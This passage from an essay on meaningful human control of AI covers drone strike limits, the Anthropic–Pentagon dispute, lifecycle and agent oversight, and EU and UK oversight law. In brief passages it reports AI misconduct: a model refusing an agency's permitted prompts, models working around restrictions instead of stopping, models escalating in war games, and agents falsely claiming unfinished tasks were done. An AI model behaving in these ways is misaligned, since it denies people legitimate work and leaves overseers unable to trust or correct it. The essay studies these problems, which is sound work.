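A lower limit reduces mistakes only by reducing the number of attacks. One attack in twenty is wrong whatever the limit, and restricting the drone to four more attacks does not make the driver of a bulldozer it has already picked out any safer.

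In practice, mistakes are rarely independent. If the software mainly fails on bulldozers, a drone over a building site may get all five attacks wrong while most of the others make no mistakes. If the average error rate is 5%, the army should still expect 50 wrong attacks, but they will be clustered. In the extreme case, all 200 drones share a fault that makes either every attack wrong or none. The army then has a 95% chance of no wrong attacks and a 5% chance of a thousand. The limit is most valuable in this case, because without it the shared fault could cause far more than a thousand wrong attacks.

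Unlike a limit on the number of attacks, an area limit can raise the share of attacks that are correct. It can do this by keeping the drones away from building sites, even though the software is no better at recognising a bulldozer.

### Where built-in rules run out

Some legal standards are hard to turn into settings. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and the advantage of destroying one tank depends on what the commander plans to do next. Arkin's governor did not remove this difficulty, since people had to supply the table of acceptable harm.

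Defenders of preset limits can argue that the officer judges proportionality before launch and sends the drone only where that judgment will still hold, so the machine does not need to judge it. This works well in an empty desert or on the open sea. But in a town, a bus may stop beside the tank a minute after the officer's judgment. A short time limit makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

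Nobody can foresee every situation, so designers also have to choose what a system does when no rule fits. For a weapon, the safe default is usually to hold fire, though this means missing some targets and sometimes losing the soldiers the weapon was protecting. In other settings, refusing to act can itself do harm. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts because of limits meant for the general public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem after learning of it. Someone therefore still has to be able to notice when a preset limit is wrong and change it.

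A model may also fail to follow its trained principles. If it followed a principle in 99.9% of cases, a million relevant requests would still produce about a thousand breaches, and people who wanted a breach would search for the requests that caused one. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

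War games also provide evidence against assuming that a model with general training will show restraint in a war. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, never chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure. In another war game, all five models tested tended to escalate. Küsters and Conradie acknowledge that models may behave differently in real operations.

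The usual response is to add a limit outside the model. For example, a model without the password to a weapon's firing system cannot fire the weapon, however it interprets its principles, unless it also finds a way around the password. Outside limits suit actions that a simple program can recognise, such as firing a weapon or sending money. They are much less useful against a misleading summary of intelligence reports, because detecting the problem requires understanding the summary.

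### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) publicly disputed who should set the limits. In July 2025 the department had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers already allowed more than its commercial policy, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

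In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. He also accepted more technical risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

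In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each exception. Fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, Amodei wrote, but today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them, and the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to improve them. Amodei objected to mass surveillance because the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) went further and called such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

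Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. Anthropic had three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would either use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions or designate it a supply chain risk, a label for companies that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, writing that the commander-in-chief decides how the military fights, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

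The two sides agreed on more than their statements suggested. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions belong to the military and that the exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. The department objected to a supplier being able to rule out a lawful use, but did not announce that it wanted to use Claude for either purpose.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and neither side disputed that Anthropic had no access to the model once the military had deployed it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two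 votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably do so.

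The courts had to decide whether the designations were lawful, which leaves open whether the maker's rules or the user's legal responsibility should govern. The case for the user is that ministers and officers answer to legislatures, courts and voters for what the military does, while a company's executives do not. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group close to President Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses. At the hearing, Judge Katsas raised a related worry that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this worry applies to any trained model, and removing two clauses from a contract would not make Claude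 more predictable.

The case for letting the maker set limits is strongest when those limits concern reliability. A crane's manufacturer sets a maximum load, even though no law forbids lifting more, because it knows when the crane will fail. Legal responsibility cannot replace this knowledge, since an officer can be fully answerable for a strike without knowing how often the model mistakes a bulldozer for a tank. The maker need not have the final say, because the department could test the model itself. A limit based on poor reliability should also lapse when reliability improves. But if the department overrides the maker's warning without such tests, it will have difficulty claiming later that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

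Surveillance is different, because knowing how a model works does not qualify a company to decide how much a government may watch its citizens. A company may still refuse to sell its product for a purpose it thinks wrong, as Thayer accepts, but this protects the public only while other suppliers refuse too. Fudan University researchers note that when the military buys from several companies, each is less able to enforce its own policy. They cite press reports that Google agreed in April to allow use for "any lawful government purpose", with some restrictive wording. Küsters and Conradie see the same problem between countries. They argue that a country that adopts limits alone puts itself at a disadvantage without achieving the humanitarian benefits, unless its rivals make commitments that others can verify.

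Some members of Congress want to set the rules for military AI themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A law would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers, and elected officials would be accountable for it. It would suit questions of surveillance better than those of reliability, because what a model can do changes with each new version.

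## Overseeing the system from design to retirement

A limit on where a drone may fly is only one of the decisions that shape what it does. People also choose the images used to train its software, the tests it must pass and who reads the strike reports. Supporters of lifecycle oversight want people to make each of these decisions deliberately, record it and have the power to say no.

### From purpose to retirement

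*The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes such a procedure for clinical research and other regulated industries, with six phases from setting objectives to operation and maintenance. For the armed drone, it helps to make data gathering, approval and modification separate phases, because different people are in charge of them, and to add retirement, which is not one of the six.

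| Stage | Who decides what | Record | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The ministry decides what the drone is for and what it must never do | Permitted and forbidden uses, with a named owner for each decision | The wording is so broad that any later use seems to fit |
| Data | Engineers choose and label the training examples | Sources, labelling rules and known gaps | The examples include no construction machinery |
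| Design | Engineers choose the sensors, the operator's screen and what happens if the radio fails | Assumptions and rejected alternatives | The screen shows "tank" but not how uncertain the software is |
| Testing | Independent testers choose the conditions and the pass mark | Results for each type of vehicle and terrain | The tests resemble the training data too closely |
| Approval | A senior official accepts the remaining risk after a legal review | The exact version approved and the conditions of use | The official signs without understanding the results |
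| Deployment | A commander chooses the area, hours and operators | The mission order and the reasons for it | The area is unlike anywhere the drone was tested |
| Monitoring | A safety officer decides which events should ground the fleet | Strikes, near misses and operators' complaints | Reports pile up unread |
| Modification | The approving official decides which changes need new tests | A comparison of the old and new versions | Someone calls a major change minor |
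| Retirement | The ministry decides when to withdraw the drone | The fate of every aircraft and copy of the software | Units keep using old stock after its experts have left |

The early records are mainly useful later in the system's life. If the ministry wrote only that the drone should "attack enemy vehicles", nobody can tell whether using it against lorries is a new use that needs new tests.

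Mistakes in the data can stay hidden until a system leaves the laboratory. Kandikatla and Radeljić mention skin-lesion assessment software that performed worse on darker skin because its training images came mostly from light-skinned patients. They also describe the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that many hospitals installed. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of admissions. A hospital can look for such problems by running a model in "shadow mode", in which nobody acts on its predictions and staff compare them with what happens to the patients.

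Retirement is easy to neglect because people see no reason to withdraw a machine that works. But the enemy's tanks change, and so does the farm machinery that the drone must not confuse with them. While the people who know the drone's weaknesses are still there, the ministry should therefore set the conditions for retiring it.

### Control by many people

The person who releases a weapon may contribute very little to the decision to attack. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof gives an example in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians and advice on which bombs to use. The pilot flies within range, a computer suggests when to release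 the satellite-guided bombs, and the pilot presses the switch, probably without seeing the target. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse whether the attack is lawful.

Ekelhof thinks it may be a mistake to ask whether this pilot has meaningful human control. The better question is whether the military organisation controls its important targeting decisions. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes how NATO makes them, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The allied governments first approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. Six phases follow, though in practice they overlap:

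1. The force commander turns the political goals into military tasks.
2. Staff study possible targets, check the intelligence and confirm that each target is lawful and serves the goals. The commander then approves a list in order of priority.
3. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units.
5. The units plan and carry out the attacks.
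6. Staff assess whether the attacks were effective and lawful, and the commander adjusts the tasks.

Most debate about autonomous weapons concerns the attack itself. Ekelhof argues that people select targets much earlier, often before anyone has considered which weapon to use, and that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 percent of the work. But American air force doctrine warns that staff caught up in the daily routine can lose sight of the goals and slip into "blind target servicing".

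The F-16 example shows that control does not have to lie with the person who presses the switch. It gives less support to autonomous weapons, because people had chosen and checked that compound before the aircraft took off, whereas nobody had checked the bulldozer. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that such weapons could be lawful in many situations if the state follows similar steps and people decide when and how to use them. But the software then has to do some of the checking that NATO staff normally do before an attack. Ekelhof warns that autonomous technology could cause an unacceptable loss of control if armies do not think carefully about changes like this, though it could also increase control by giving people better information.

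Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, apply the idea of shared control to teams of soldiers and machines in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. They argue that control depends on the people, the machines and the setting together, and that several people exercise it over time. In a summary with the same title, van Diggelen (2023) distinguishes *prior control*, where people make a moral decision before a problem occurs, from *real-time control*, where they make it during the problem or shortly before.

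The TNO researchers also propose "team design patterns", reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines. In one, the machine does the tasks that raise no moral question, and the person takes over when they notice one that does. Van Diggelen also suggests that software could recognise morally sensitive situations and leave the decision to a person. Neither approach would reliably have saved the bulldozer, because an operator may not be watching, and software that classifies the target as a tank with high confidence would not refer the decision to a person. Van Diggelen also suggests keeping armed ground robots on open battlefields and out of towns, which avoids this problem because neither the operator nor the software has to recognise anything during the attack.

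### Turning tracking and tracing into requirements

Ekelhof describes an organisation that already exists, but the designer of a new system has to decide who will control it and how. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, derives nine principles for this from research on weapons, cars and medicine. Two of them are the tracking and tracing conditions. The other seven ask designers to:

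- identify both the people close to the system's operation, such as a driver, and the more distant ones, such as engineers and regulators;
- treat the machine, its users and the institutions around it as one system, and test its parts;
- apply the idea of meaningful human control both when designing the system and when evaluating it later;
- plan for improvement through deliberate updates and through learning from experience;
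- involve the people with a stake in the system in its design and evaluation;
- state clearly what the person does and what the machine does;
- provide a backup in case control fails.

To meet the tracing condition, a designer draws a chain from each person to the machine and asks what that person knows and can do. If a link is weak, the designer can require training or a licence, or add a second person as a backup. To meet the tracking condition, the designer lists the people whose reasons matter, records their reasons and checks that the system's behaviour follows them.

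Calvert illustrates the approach with AI that diagnoses patients. The hospital must first decide whether the doctor, the supplier or the hospital itself is ultimately responsible for a diagnosis. A doctor then reviews each diagnosis before anyone decides on treatment, and the software alerts the doctor when its confidence is low. Doctors, patients' groups and regulators help revise the arrangement.

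The principles are more useful for tracing than for tracking. A hospital can easily check whether a doctor has had the right training, but making a model respond to the doctor's reasons is a technical design problem, which Calvert doesn't address. A hospital could therefore map a perfect chain of control for a model that doesn't respond to one of the reasons the hospital has listed.

Cummings proposed "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons because people make mistakes with automation and machines do many tasks better. Calvert replies that certifying a machine is itself a way for people to control it from a distance. This is reasonable, but the certificate is only useful while the machine remains unchanged from when it was certified.

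### An update after approval

In an invented example, the drone's manufacturer retrains its software to find tanks under camouflage nets. Before release, engineers test the old and new versions on 1,000 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, including 50 bulldozers.

| Test result | Approved version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks recognised, out of 1,000 | 900 | 960 |
| Civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks, out of 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
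| Bulldozers mistaken for tanks, out of 50 | 2 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 97.5% |

The update has raised the system's error rate for bulldozers from 4% to 20%, but it looks like an improvement because the system finds more tanks and makes no more mistakes about civilian vehicles overall.

Engineers should catch this at the modification stage, before the new version reaches any drone. They should compare the two versions' errors on each type of vehicle and, if errors rise for any civilian type, send the update back to the official who approved the original. That official can reject it or approve it only for places without construction work. This works only if someone has already included bulldozers in the test and recorded which version the approval covered.

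Monitoring is a poor substitute because several bulldozer drivers might die before the pattern of mistakes became clear. Suppose the drones encounter ten bulldozers a month. The updated software would still have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of making no mistakes in a month. Two or more mistakes in a month would not prove that anything had changed either, since the old version had about a 6% chance of making that many.

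Calvert calls a deliberate change like this one *distal updating*, because it comes from people at a distance from the operation, such as designers or regulators. In *proximal updating*, the operator or the machine learns from experience. Calvert presents both as ways to improve control, but while learning from experience makes sense for an operator, it is riskier for a machine. If a drone's software keeps learning after approval, its behaviour can change without anyone deciding to change it, so the official has no chance to reject the change. The manufacturer can avoid this by collecting the new data, retraining the software off the drone and testing the result as an ordinary update.

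An update can also make the operator's knowledge outdated. An operator who has learned from experience that the drone handles building sites well will still trust it there after an update has made it less reliable at those sites. The tracing condition may then fail even though the operator is as skilled and attentive as before, so the unit needs new training along with the new software.

### Agents that choose their own steps

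An AI agent receives a goal and works out the intermediate steps itself. Nobody can list everything it might do to manage a professor's correspondence, the way testers can list the vehicles a drone may encounter. Baum and colleagues argue that watching the agent does not solve this problem, because a person who approves every message loses the benefit of having an agent, and one who reviews the overall pattern afterwards may find the harm too late. In one of their examples, an agent sends an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people over time. Each has a good reason to see it, but together the messages spread confidential work more widely than the head of the research group would accept.

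Their alternative, *anticipatory oversight*, moves most of the person's work to before and after the agent acts. The head first writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content:

- purposes, such as answering routine messages and arranging meetings;
- boundaries on the actions, tools and data that the agent may use;
- considerations for cases that the rules do not settle, such as the importance of mentoring students;
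- triggers for asking a person, such as an unfamiliar request or an unusual number of refusals.

The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards the head compares the agent's actions with the agenda, revises the agenda and lets the agent continue, so the head does not have to think of everything at the start. For instance, the head may see how far the manuscript has spread, realise that it needs stricter confidentiality than the university requires, and add that rule to the next version.

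Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the technology. People must be able to express reasons and exceptions in the agenda, which a flat list of rules would lose. They must be able to read the agent's records and see patterns across many actions, which would be impossible if the records were a million separate justifications. Revisions must take effect quickly and reliably, without the model having to be fully retrained each time.

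They also distinguish four ways the process can fail. The head may write a poor agenda, the technology may fail to put it into a form the agent can use, the agent may not follow it, or nobody may inspect the results properly. The provider has to answer for the technology failing to convert the agenda and for the agent not following it. The head has to answer for a poor agenda or careless inspection, unless the provider made the records unreadable.

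Current agents do not seem to meet these requirements. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers deliberately tried to make working agents misbehave and found eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so inspectors need evidence other than the agent's report. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until the technology meets the requirements. They leave open how much activity a person can inspect before losing concentration, which may decide whether the method is practical.

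### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed a framework with practical guidance on the same problem, and the minister for digital development launched it at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

Under the first part of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should assess and limit risks "upfront" by deciding which uses suit an agent and defining its limits and permissions. Under the second, they should "make humans meaningfully accountable", which includes allocating responsibilities clearly inside and outside the organisation and setting checkpoints where a person must approve what the agent does. The remaining two parts cover technical controls and the responsibilities of end users.

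Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists the factors that determine an agent's risk: how much error the field can tolerate, whether it can reach sensitive data, how complex the task is and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. An agent should have only the tools and data it needs, and the organisation should have a way to take it offline if it malfunctions.

Reversibility is a useful guide to which actions of the professor's agent should need approval. The professor can rearrange a meeting that the agent wrongly declined but cannot recall a manuscript once someone has read it, so it would be sensible to require approval for sending unpublished work but not for declining meetings. The agent could still turn away too many students, because it needs access to the calendar to do its job, and the professor would have to inspect the pattern of refusals.

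The framework also recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to a supervising agent or a user. If the supervisor is an agent, the organisation has to follow the chain of supervisors until it reaches a person.

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In May 2026 IMDA added case studies from companies that had applied the guidance, covering topics such as multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, leaving out agents that negotiate with one another and oversight shared by several people.

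### Who can stop a particular act?

When many people share control, none of them may be able to stop a particular act. Suppose NATO's staff approve a compound as a target for an F-16, and a school then moves into it. The pilot cannot see the school and trusts the staff, who trusted intelligence that was correct when they read it. The pilot therefore bombs the school, even though everyone has done their part.

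People who share control may also rely too much on each other. If three reviewers each independently catch 80% of dangerous faults, only 0.8% get past all three (0.2³). If the second and third reviewers only check that the first one signed, 20% get through, even though all three have signed the file.

Defenders of lifecycle oversight can reply that *stage gates* and named owners prevent this. At a stage gate, the system cannot move to the next stage until a named person has examined the evidence and agreed. Similarly, the commander in NATO's process can already reject a target or suspend it for lack of intelligence. In the school example, the owner of the target list would have to confirm shortly before take-off that the intelligence was still current, and an officer on duty would need the authority to call the pilot back.

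This works well when everybody had expected somebody else to act, but only if the owners have enough time and knowledge to judge the evidence and can refuse without damaging their careers. Baum and colleagues warn that written agendas and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the system does. If an owner has approved hundreds of systems and never refused or questioned one, the gate may be oversight theatre too.

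Stage gates also cannot stop an act already under way. The drone's last gate is its launch, and after that, preventing a mistaken attack depends on a person having a real chance to intervene while the radio works.

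## Giving a person a real chance to intervene

Suppose the radio works this time. The operator's screen shows a vehicle, the word "tank", a twenty-second countdown and a button that cancels the attack. To save the bulldozer's driver, the operator needs a picture clear enough to show the blade, time to look at it, and the knowledge that the software confuses bulldozers with tanks. The operator must also be allowed to cancel without asking a superior, and the signal must reach the drone before it fires. Even then, an operator who expects to be punished for sparing a real tank may not press the button.

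A person who is supposed to change an outcome needs information, understanding, time, authority, a working means of stopping the system, and freedom from penalty for using it. These needs are hard to meet together. If an army met each one 90% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would meet all six only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

### What the person needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Their main example is software that looks for bleeding in head scans, highlights suspect areas and gives a probability. A radiologist reads the scan and decides what to do.

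Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the radiologist notices it and interprets it correctly. Information can arrive too late or be scattered across several systems, and some of it cannot be seen in any single case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the example of hiring software whose maker promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate is only 75% of the men's, but a recruiter who sees one application at a time cannot know that. A recruiter who sees the figure still has to judge what it means, because picking one more woman would have made the rates equal.

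A person can understand a system without knowing how it calculates its answers. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, point out that even designers find many AI systems hard to understand fully. Knowing which kinds of bleeding the software tends to miss is more useful to the radiologist than knowing how it works internally.

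Abbink and colleagues also describe drivers of partly automated cars who may have too little time to take over, and drone pilots who must decide in a split second whether to strike. Office work can leave as little time to think. If an official has to review 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, each gets 72 seconds. If a proper check takes six minutes, the official can check only 80 of them and has to sign the other 320 without a proper check. Having too little to do is also a problem because, as Gaube and colleagues note, people are bad at staying alert when they watch passively for long periods.

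To intervene, a person must also be able to act and have a suitable action available. Gaube and colleagues count permission, skill, willingness and a correct grasp of the situation as parts of this ability. A suitable action must address the danger without unacceptable drawbacks. For instance, stopping the software in an automated insulin pump does not remove the patient's need for insulin, so somebody must have another way of supplying it.

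Employers can undermine all this without changing the software, for example by setting productivity targets that reward people for accepting its outputs quickly. Agreeing with the system is also safer for reviewers, because they can blame the software for errors they accept, whereas wrongly overruling it is visibly their own mistake. McClune's *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (2026) argues that the law requires someone who can override AI systems but that the systems penalise that person. McClune also cites a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading, and blames the volume of work.

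When a person on the spot cannot act in time, someone else may still prevent the next mistake. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. In *real-time* oversight, a radiologist corrects one patient's report. In *systemic* oversight, a designer sees that performance is falling across many patients and retrains the software. In *compliance* oversight, an officer enforces regulations and contracts, for example by using patients' reports to demand retraining. The layers work together only if people pass warnings between them, so the radiologist needs a way to report a pattern of mistakes as well as correct each one.

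Without these conditions, oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union has turned several of these needs into legal requirements. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

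| Item | What overseers must be able to do | What the item leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | How much time they have for monitoring |
| 4(b) | Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such a system's output | Whether this awareness changes their decisions |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | How to check that they do |
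| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether their employer will hold it against them |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | Whether they can do so before the harm occurs |

Information and understanding receive the most attention. Authority comes mainly from another provision, which applies to deployers, the bodies that use the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act covers. Neither article mentions the time an overseer needs or protects an overseer from being penalised for an override. A court could read both into "necessary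 support", but a deployer could just as easily take the phrase to mean only technical help.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, if EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can have very serious consequences.

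None of this applies yet. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

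### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Item 4(b) concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without adequate checking. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider, which builds the system, to enable awareness of this bias. But the deployer controls many of the causes, such as how many cases each person reviews, how tired they get and what training they receive. A provider could put a warning on the screen while the deployer still allows 72 seconds per case.

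Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning should not be enough. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they read it as requiring measures that reduce over-reliance. They also think it plausible that deployers have a duty to address the causes they control. Their reading is sensible, but regulators or courts would have to adopt it, and providers could cite the words "remain aware" to argue for doing less.

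A breach would be difficult to prove under either reading. If a radiologist agrees with the software about a scan and both are wrong, the radiologist may have deferred to it or made the same mistake independently. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that showing a bias usually requires examining many decisions, and that recreating the work as an experiment would be expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records. Time stamps could show, for instance, that someone approved a hundred complicated cases at five seconds each. That would be good evidence of poor oversight, even if it could not explain any particular mistake.

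The Act also exempts some systems from these duties. A provider can decide for itself that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk because it only supports a person's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can do damage in exactly these cases, since the person may follow the system's suggestion without noticing its influence. The duty to make people aware of this bias then no longer applies, because it covers only high-risk systems.

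### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU privacy law, restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rest solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person affected has consented. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

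In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use when they consider loan applications. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain the ruling, a lender's final decision can count as automated if it was decisively based on the automated score, even if someone at the lender had the power to decide otherwise. The court looked at the whole process of granting the loan, including what happened before the application reached that person.

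Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with Article 14 and still make an automated decision under Article 22. A bank might train its loan officers, warn them about automation bias and let them override the AI system's score, yet the score could still determine the outcome of nearly every application.

A high rate of agreement is ambiguous, however. Loan officers who follow the score in 98% of cases may be deferring to it, or they may have examined each application and found the score right. An investigator could tell the difference by looking at what the officers knew besides the score, how long they took and what they did when the score was clearly wrong. European regulators could ask such questions in 2027, when they plan a coordinated enforcement action on automated decisions in recruitment, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

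### Presence is not enough

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its finding that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers of automated decisions to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available.

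The Joint Committee on Human Rights' test requires more than an override button, because an official who is free to reject a recommendation may still be unable to think about the case independently of it. The finding is not law, but the committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls on the government to introduce a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee also objects that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though these organisations are often less able to identify risks.

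The person affected by a decision may be better placed to spot a mistake than the official reviewing it. For example, a claimant might know that the software has confused two people with the same name, when the official sees only a fraud score. But the claimant can help only after learning that software was involved and finding someone who will listen. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports the committee's recommendation that organisations using systems with significant effects say so and explain what the systems are for. Article 26 of the AI Act similarly requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them. Crick argues that notice, reasons, challenge and redress are part of the same system of control as monitoring and technical intervention.

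California has chosen a weaker test for the workplace. From July 2027, employers there may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must first corroborate its output. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) compares this with a dispute over Amazon's dismissal of a warehouse worker in Baltimore. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process.

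SmarterArticles questions the value of a human decision when the person checks the machine with the machine's own numbers. A supervisor who sees only that a worker packed 80 boxes an hour against a target of 100 can confirm that the figure is below the target, but would have to talk to the worker or look at the repair log to find out whether the conveyor belt was broken. Corroboration would be a real safeguard only if regulators required evidence from outside the system rather than accepting a second look at the same figure.

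### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Researchers documented automation bias in aviation and other fields long before the current generation of AI, and one early study examined the effect of making people accountable for their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier cite later work in medicine, recruitment, public administration and national security, including an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn across nine countries. People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, and trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier say that researchers do not yet understand well how the two tendencies interact.

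Gaube and colleagues draw on studies published between 2019 and 2025, including a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations by Vaccaro and colleagues. They conclude that overseers can miss wrong outputs, fail to intervene effectively, and introduce errors and biases of their own. They therefore distinguish three standards of success. The lowest requires a person to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The next requires the person to find and correct the system's errors. The highest, which they call *synergy*, requires the person and the system together to do better than either alone.

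Simple arithmetic shows why synergy is difficult. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the overseer mistakenly overturns. Oversight reduces the total number of errors only if

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

In the following invented example, the same radiologist reviews 1,000 scans under different conditions. The radiologist always corrects 60% of the software's errors.

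| Situation | Errors by the software alone | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist overturns 4% of correct outputs | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
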